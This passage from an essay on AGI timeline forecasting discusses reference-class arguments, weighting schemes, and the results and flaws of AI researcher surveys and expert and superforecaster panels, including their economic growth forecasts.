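Hanson gives a similar warning about AI. He suggests that growth has suddenly accelerated perhaps four times, with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He expects people to find excuses for treating the next acceleration as an exception, much as they decided during the dotcom boom that the old economic rules no longer applied. He recommends "a wary open mind".

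Yudkowsky quotes this argument in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) and contrasts it with one from a user of the LessWrong forum. The user had classed the idea that AI could rapidly make itself more intelligent with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and dismissed it because such beliefs had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson's class makes another great acceleration seem natural, while the forum user's makes it seem absurd. Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" because each side can always respond to the other's class with one it prefers.

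Yudkowsky suspects that in such cases people search for a class that supports what they already believe. He has also objected that AGI differs from the members of these classes more than they differ from one another. Comparing these differences is a useful test, which a new tram line passes easily. The test is harder to apply to Hanson's four accelerations, because the evolution of brains and the spread of steam engines have so little in common that almost any upheaval could join the class. But a class that varied tells a forecaster very little about timing. Hanson's own estimates also changed considerably. In a 1998 article listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, historical trends suggested a faster mode of growth in about a century and a half. Two years later, his growth-mode paper suggested one within a century.

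Yudkowsky's complaint applies best to people who name one reference class and then refuse to discuss how AI differs from it. It gives no reason to think forecasts built from details are accurate. People can select details as easily as classes, and the curriculum team selected details without noticing.

### Whether to drop the term

Kokotajlo blamed part of the confusion on the term "outside view". His essay *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) opens with someone's claim that nobody has seen AGI take off, so people can understand it only through outside views. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since an outside view works best when there are many past cases to learn from.

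Kokotajlo then listed things he had heard people call an outside view. Some involved reference classes, such as Davidson's four. Others involved extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, or just feeling that an idea sounded like science fiction. His list of "inside views" was just as mixed, and Cotra's brain-based model appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about a fifth of people who said "outside view" were using a reference class.

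His main worry was that people were using the name of one method, which research on planning supports, to lend credibility to other methods that the research had never tested. For example, someone who suspects that people working on AI are too excited about it might add ten years to a forecast "on the outside view". But the ten years would come from intuition, and the forecaster might have overlooked biases that push the other way.

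Kokotajlo recommended saying which method one is using, and calling a comparison an "analogy" if it rests on few cases or a loose resemblance. By that standard, the comparison with electricity and Hanson's comparison with the growth transitions are both analogies. METR's time horizon is a trend. The rate at which mathematicians settle conjectures comes from a proper reference class, but its connection to AGI is doubtful.

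Some readers defended the old terms. One reviewer argued that misuse is no reason to give up a term, since people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism". The reviewer thought it would be enough to pause before saying "outside view" and ask others what they mean by it. Another commenter saw a real difference between reasoning from patterns, roughly what the first list contains, and reasoning from mechanisms, but agreed that the label had made Hanson's argument sound stronger than it was. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his original proposal.

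The distinction between patterns and mechanisms seems worth keeping, but it doesn't show which forecasts to trust. The record of 46 rail projects is a good reason to doubt a railway budget, but it gives us little reason to prefer an argument about AGI just because that argument also uses a pattern.

### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini think the dispute is less about AI than about the history of technology. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to arrive and remake society, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider this inevitable, and weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower change, whereas strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

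According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could people tell if it were? How long a period of technological change can one sensibly study or predict? And do new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles? They argue that knowing how current AI works doesn't settle any of these.

On the last question, the same past can support different forecasts. Technological progress accelerates if innovations outpace obstacles and stagnates if they don't. Transformationalists point to the long exponential improvement in computer chips. In response, skeptics can cite economic research that found research productivity halves about every 13 years, so maintaining the same rate of improvement takes ever more researchers. But skeptics also misread curves. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted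 an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. US internet use has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on transformationalists. They say that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must accept that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows a fairly constant long-term pattern, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Kurzweil has to assume all of this, but someone making a forecast for 2030 can assume much less. Someone who extends METR's time horizon has to assume that a trend measured since 2019 will last a few more years, but doesn't need a view on the previous ten thousand years. Fisher and Severini were writing in January 2025, two months before METR published that trend.

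Different views of history also cannot explain every disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same small group and use the same model, yet they differed by 40 years on the date by which they were 90% confident an automated coder would exist. Fisher and Severini's account fits the dispute between Kurzweil and his critics much better than it fits arguments about the next few years of AI research.

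### Weighting several classes

If no single class is right, a forecaster can average the probabilities from several. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ambitious research goals imply a 3% chance of AGI within ten years, past economic transformations imply 10%, and AI's own recent progress implies 60%. With equal weights, the average is 24%. A sceptic who gives the classes weights of 60%, 30% and 10% gets 11%, and an enthusiast who reverses those weights gets 39%. The two now disagree about weights instead of classes, and their forecasts are still 28 percentage points apart.

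Evidence can change the weights. Suppose that AI's progress over the past two years had a 40% chance of happening if the third class, AI's own record, is the right guide, but only a 10% chance if either of the other classes is. The third class's weight should then rise fourfold relative to the others, which changes equal weights to 1:1:4 and raises the chance of AGI from 24% to 42%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would make the weights 1:1:16.

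| Starting weights (research goals, transformations, AI's own record) | Before the evidence | After one piece | After two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24% | 42% | 54% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 11% | 22% | 40% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 39% | 53% | 58% |

After one piece of evidence, the sceptic and the enthusiast are 30 points apart, slightly more than before, but after a second the gap narrows to 18 points.

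Equal weights are not a neutral starting point, because the average depends on how the forecaster draws up the list of classes and can change without any new information about AI. Adding mathematical conjectures as a fourth class, with a 5% chance, lowers the equally weighted average from 24% to just under 20%. Splitting AI's record into two classes instead, one for computing power and one for time horizons, each with a 60% chance, raises it to 33%.

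Construction researchers can test the weights they use against finished projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to the most similar projects. They also describe a study of simulated decisions in which combining a reference class with a detailed model produced smaller errors than using either alone. AI forecasters have no finished cases against which to test their weights.

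Forecasters also have trouble justifying a figure like "four times as likely". The history of ambitious research goals doesn't imply any particular rate of progress on programming tasks, so they have to guess how surprising the recent rate would be on that view. But AI's own record fits the recent progress automatically, because the forecaster used that progress to calculate the 60%. Using it again to raise the weight of that class counts the same evidence twice. To avoid this, a forecaster could write down what each class implies for next year's time horizon or economic growth, and change the weights only after seeing the results.

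## Surveys of AI researchers

A forecaster who is unsure how much weight to give each comparison can ask AI researchers to weigh the evidence themselves. Such polls go back to 1972, when the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most expected it to take 50 years or more.

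Later polls mostly questioned people at a particular meeting, and the results varied widely. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes two. In 2006 the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on building AGI gave a median of 2040 for a machine that could pass as human in conversation. The Dartmouth milestone was harder, but the two meetings also attracted very different people.

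### Four groups, one questionnaire

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, sent the same questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. It used the older, weaker definition of HLMI, which covers most professions rather than every task. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, or ticked "never".

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
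|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Participants at the AGI conferences gave the earliest median, as one would expect of researchers who had chosen to work on AGI. Their median was only eight to ten years earlier than those of the other groups, a small gap for such small samples, and individuals within each group differed far more. The groups disagreed more about what would happen after HLMI. The median AGI conference participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of HLMI, while the median highly cited author gave 50%.

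The overall median was 2040, and many people have quoted it as the view of AI experts. It matches the AGI group's median because that group supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The average of the groups' medians is 2047. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who later ran a larger survey, objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only the 29 highly cited authors were leading experts. The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer to the 50% question, but 28 gave it to the 90% question, and counting them would have moved that median later than 2075.

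The philosophy conference produced the most surprising result. Many of its participants doubted grand claims about AI, yet the group's median was slightly earlier than those of the two technical groups. Perhaps the firmest doubters did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the conference's main speakers, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, using personal emails, and three replied. Those three did not expect HLMI especially late, but they may have little in common with the 25 who still did not reply.

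### The AI Impacts surveys

To avoid relying on attendees of particular meetings, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the next two. All three used the stricter definition of HLMI and told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

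| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

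Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

The date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a survey that a different team ran in late 2019, found a similar date, with a 50% chance by 2060, though it changed the wording of many questions. The team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. That group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few people were reached that the change could be due to chance.

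The forecast date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that time. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but that doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

Both surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average, the forecast dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. These dates were already nearer, so they had less room to move earlier, but the small shift still suggests that respondents revised their general impression of AI more than their expectations for particular tasks.

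### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts built an experiment into each survey. It asked a random half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a definite forecast could answer either question from the same probability curve.

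In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked to name a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, while those who were asked for probabilities put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both versions of the question equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Asking for probabilities produced later dates in all three surveys, and for nearer milestones as well as HLMI.

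A second random split determined whether respondents were asked about tasks or occupations. AI Impacts later published the raw answers from 2023, without any curve-fitting. The median answers were as follows.

| What respondents had to estimate | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
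| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

AI researchers from the same conferences put the chance that machines will be able to do all human work within 20 years at 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on which randomly assigned version of the question they saw.

The first difference may arise because people asked to name a year for a 90% chance assume that the event will happen. People given periods of 10, 20 and 40 years may instead treat them as a scale and spread their probabilities along it.

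The wording matters less for comparisons over time, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 answers. The surveys are therefore good evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but much weaker evidence for any particular date.

### Every task but not every job

Full automation of labour and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are almost the same milestone, but in the 2023 results the forecast date for full automation is 69 years later. The gap was more than 60 years in the earlier surveys too.

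The two sets of questions differed in other ways too. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs that are hard to automate may have made them more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also suggests that some people thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines even though they were told not to.

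Physical work can't be the whole explanation. When respondents named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years but the job of an AI researcher in 109. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. These answers conflict even more clearly, because AI research consists of tasks, few of them physical.

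Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. But a researcher with a settled view of when machines will be able to do all human work should give nearly the same date whether asked about tasks or jobs. The 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had no such view and formed one while filling in the survey, which took about 16 minutes in 2023. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

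A large sample doesn't remove the error caused by a question's wording. If 2,778 people make unrelated mistakes, many of them cancel out, and the average can be better than almost any single guess. But wording pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction, so the error would remain even if ten times as many people replied.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the data for AI Impacts, checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Adamczewski proposes treating the two milestones as one, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This makes it harder to quote only the date one prefers. But 2073 is a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers, and there is no reason to think researchers would settle on it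 if they thought about the question longer.

Individual forecasts also vary widely around the combined figure. In a quarter of the individual curves, the chance by 2048 was below 1%, and in another quarter it was above 60%. On occupations alone, forecasts for the end of the century cluster near 0% and near 100%. Respondents seem not to know how divided they are. When AI Impacts asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

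### Differences between researchers

Researchers' forecasts differ most by the region where they studied. In 2016, those who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. In 2023, the forecast from those who had studied in Asia was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined. The two surveys' comparisons are different, but they suggest that the gap had narrowed. Access to different information is unlikely to explain the gap, because many of the researchers who studied in Asia now work elsewhere and they publish at the same conferences as the others. In 2016, both groups expected machines to be able to drive trucks in a little over ten years. They disagreed most about the most distant milestones, where experience with current systems helps least.

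Neither seniority nor citation count made a significant difference to respondents' HLMI dates in 2016 or 2023. Specialism also seems to matter little. Grace and colleagues compared their results with those of Walsh, who had asked a wider range of people a nearly identical question. The median dates were 2057 for their own machine learning researchers, 2061 for Walsh's AI experts and 2065 for Walsh's roboticists.

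These surveys can't show whether researchers at the companies building the most capable models expect HLMI sooner than academics do. The 2023 survey found little connection between HLMI dates and whether a person worked in industry or at a university, or the other personal characteristics it examined, except region. But AI Impacts published no separate dates for industry and university researchers. "Industry" also covers any company whose staff publish research, and the companies building the most capable models are only a small part of it.

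In surveys of AI researchers, the wording of questions has affected the answers at least as much as anything the surveys measured about the respondents.

### Who replies

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached did not take part. This could bias the results if their views differed from those of the researchers who did, so AI Impacts tried to keep opinion from affecting who replied. It described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", offered $50, and sent several reminders. It also looked up public information on 589 people who had not replied and 369 who had.

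People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher on the list. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. The first three differences should hardly affect the dates, because those groups expected HLMI at about the same time as everyone else. People in Asia expected it earlier, so if a third of those invited had studied there, correcting for their lower response rate would make the average date about half a year earlier.

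The more worrying bias would be a difference in opinions about AI between those who respond and those who don't, which public records can't reveal. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, responds to such worries in the organization's *FAQ*. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few quit in protest at the survey's contents. Few respondents had a special interest in the subject. Grace knows of some people who refused to take part because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of nonrespondents, though she doubts that the share is that high.

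These are good reasons to think that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. They are weaker evidence that the survey captured the views of researchers like Dreyfus, who think the subject is a waste of time and delete the invitation. They also can't correct for selection into the field, since people who expect little of AI are less likely to enter it.

Open surveys have a much bigger problem with self-selection. In 2025 the AI Futures Project invited anyone interested to forecast AI's progress that year. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median forecast for HLMI was 2030, 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts figure. Part of the difference comes from the milestone, which was easier because it covered only cognitive tasks, and from two more years of AI progress. But people who volunteer for a forecasting exercise run by the group behind *AI 2027* probably expect AI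 to advance quickly.

### How old the answers are

The best survey evidence dates from October 2023, after the release of GPT-4 but before developers had released models that reason at length before answering, or agents that can finish a day's programming. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics unaided within 27 years. Three years later, Understanding AI reported that a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

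AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon, but they do not appear to be public yet, and the answers are already two years old. Another group surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers for a 2025 study, but Grace reports that only 4% of the people contacted replied, so non-response is a more serious concern there.

Researchers may now expect HLMI much earlier than 2047, since one eventful year moved the date by 13 years. But the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had seen most of the recent progress by spring 2026, and their median for AGI was still 2050, even though their definition excludes physical work.

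## Panels of trained forecasters and specialists

Most people who answered the AI Impacts surveys spent about 15 minutes on a subject they had seldom thought about. Participants in panels and tournaments do more work. The organisers choose them for their expertise or forecasting record, usually pay them, and ask them to write down their reasons. Panel organisers also ask the same people some questions more than once, which shows whether individuals have changed their minds.

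Organisers can also score forecasts. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, 0.25 if they say 50%, and 0.30 if they say 100%. But organisers can't score a forecast about 2050 for another 24 years.

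Superforecasters earn the name through their scores. Most finished in the top 2% in one year of a tournament on world events that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but most AGI forecasts cover periods much longer than 300 days.

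### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in one of the dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

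Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers expected the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce agreement. The two groups did not agree, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the institute, reports that they differed more about AI than about any other subject.

One question was when a single AI system would pass four tests. It had to hold a two-hour conversation without judges exposing it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Another question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. A follow-up survey over the next few months, without prizes or teamwork, added two harder milestones.

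| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes all four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 | 46% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as deeply | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output rises more than 15% above its previous peak in one year | 4% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

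The superforecasters were more sceptical on every milestone, so differences in definition can't explain the gap between the groups. But each group's own answers depended heavily on the definition. In the same year, a separate group of superforecasters from the forecasting company Good Judgment gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, according to *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A journalist could therefore have reported the superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2070 as 13%, 40% or more than 50%.

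The experts' figures come from very few people. At most 24 experts answered the question about the four tests, and nine of those specialised in AI. Five AI specialists answered the Bostrom question.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

The teams' written summaries suggest that members understood the opposing arguments. One team traced its disagreement to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Members who expected AGI soon pointed to the language and image models of the previous two years. Others replied that people had worked on AI for about 75 years and that many optimistic predictions had failed. They were choosing between AI's own record and the record of ambitious research goals, and no fact available in 2022 could settle that choice.

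They also disagreed about whether larger versions of existing models would be enough to reach AGI. Some thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough, while others noted that AI had often reached milestones sooner than researchers expected. One team suggested deferring to Cotra and to users of the Metaculus website, who had studied the question for longer. That advice would do little to persuade someone who thought those people had studied AI because they already expected a lot from it.

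Part of the disagreement was about measurable trends. Hadshar put some of the superforecasters' predictions about computing costs and spending into Cotra's brain-based model and kept her estimates of the computation required. The chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2050 fell from a little under half to about 20%. Results on such trends might have changed some minds, but most arrived after the tournament ended. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. However, its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate across all subjects.

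The institute later tried again with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI's dangers. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that one side gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither side changed its forecast much, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap. They disagreed about risk rather than dates, but the result suggests that more time to argue would not have produced agreement in 2022 either.

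### The monthly panel

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in summer 2025 and is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

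In the April and May 2026 wave, the experts' forecasts came to roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive before then, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, so the superforecasters reach 40% three years sooner.

Each figure is the product of the median answers to two questions, whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if so, when. The figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50%, 90% and 40%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' individual forecasts for AGI by 2050 are about 48%, 72% and 12%, with a median of 48%.

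Panellists in the same wave forecast how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. They divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Superforecasters' answers were almost the same.

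Levels 9 and 10 roughly match the definition of transformative AI, so the experts on average give about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Their medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two forecasts are compatible because AI could transform society without beating top professionals in every office job. The figures also differ because the first is an average, which a few very confident panellists can raise, while the second comes from medians.

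The institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded to the ranking question both times, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

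This is better evidence of changing opinion than a comparison of two surveys with different respondents. The change is also much smaller than the 13-year shift in the AI Impacts date between 2022 and 2023, though a ranking is hard to compare with a date.

Superforecasters no longer consistently expect slower AI progress than experts do. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration*, a pilot study published in August 2025, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that effective computation would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while experts gave 20%. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found few differences between the two groups in the panel's first three waves, but where they did differ, experts usually expected more progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, also from the institute, describes a question in the fourth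 wave on which superforecasters still gave a date one year later than experts did.

By spring 2026, however, superforecasters expected AGI three years before the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The public's median was 2037.

This change is partly due to who counts as an expert. The tournament's experts specialised in global dangers, while the panel's include many economists and policy researchers. But the superforecasters have also changed their minds. Those who answered the ranking question both times moved about twice as far as the experts.

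The wording of questions can cause problems even on a carefully run panel. In an early wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of panellists would choose each description in 2030. It reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the expected share of panellists is different from the probability of the scenario. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, and so would someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it. The institute corrected the wording in its report and in its introduction to the panel. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

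### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus is an open website where anyone can forecast. As of February 2026, its nearly 2,000 forecasts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. But over the year to February 2026, the 25% and 50% dates each moved two years later, while the institute's panel moved toward earlier dates.

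Because the Metaculus definition includes robotics but demands less office work than the panel's, it is unclear which milestone should come first.

Samotsvety is a small group of very successful forecasters who have studied AI closely. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 they gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, though 80,000 Hours puts the 2030 figure at about 28%. They defined AGI as a system that can pass a demanding version of the Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts.

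The tournament, Metaculus and Samotsvety used different definitions, though 80,000 Hours treats them as the same. The tournament had a video game where Metaculus has robots, and Samotsvety used only the conversation test. The difference between Metaculus and the tournament makes their disagreement more striking. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus users gave even odds of reaching their milestone by 2040, even though it included robots, while the tournament's superforecasters gave even odds only by 2060.

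Samotsvety's forecast came less than three months later, though ChatGPT had appeared in between. Its members and the tournament's superforecasters all had excellent short-term forecasting records, yet they made very different forecasts about AGI. Samotsvety gave about a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, while the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm its existence by then.

Metaculus users are not a representative sample, and those who forecast AGI are probably more interested in AI than most good forecasters. 80,000 Hours raises the same concern about Samotsvety. Their interest may have helped them notice what others missed, or they may have become interested because they already expected AGI soon. These groups also share members with other forecasting projects. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, co-wrote *AI 2027* and now forecasts for the AI Futures Project, so the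 early dates from these sources are not independent evidence.

### Economists and AI specialists

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked what would happen to the American economy if AI progressed quickly. Co-author Philip Tetlock's research helped establish the idea of superforecasters. The team kept answers from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants needed eight hours on average to finish, and only about 3% of the experts invited did so.

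Participants read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and gave the probability that each would best match reality. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

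| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Growth in the late 2040s, overall forecast | Growth in the late 2040s, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
| AI specialists | 16% | 3.0% a year | 5.3% a year |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% a year | 4.0% a year |
| General public | 18% | 2.8% a year | 4.5% a year |

The economists and AI specialists nearly agreed about AI itself but differed more about its effect on economic growth. One group's median forecast was 5.3% a year, which would double the economy in about 13 years, and the other's was 3.5%, which would take 20. Neither median comes close to the 30% a year that Davidson calls explosive growth, even in a world where machines do most things better than people.

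Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to the time companies need to adopt a new technology, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates. The survey displayed those rates prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled the forecasts towards the past rates.

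Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects and much less about how fast AI will improve. They divided the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For growth around 2030, about 84% came from individuals' uncertainty about their own forecasts, 16% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

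The method probably exaggerates this contrast. It combines slow and moderate progress into one category, so if one economist expects an assistant and another expects AI that can do a week's programming, the calculation counts their disagreement as economic. Economists differed widely over slow progress, with a quarter giving it less than a 17% chance and another quarter giving it more than 60%. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so if two economists agree about AI in 2030 but not in 2045, their forecasts for the late 2040s would appear to differ only because of economics.

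In February 2026 the institute's panel answered the same questions. Its members thought rapid progress more likely than Karger's participants had, but gave similar growth forecasts. The median expert gave only a 10% chance that growth would exceed 6% a year in the late 2040s.

The two waves after the AGI forecasts of April and May covered AI's risks and benefits instead. In the later one, from June and July, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the same experts expected American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

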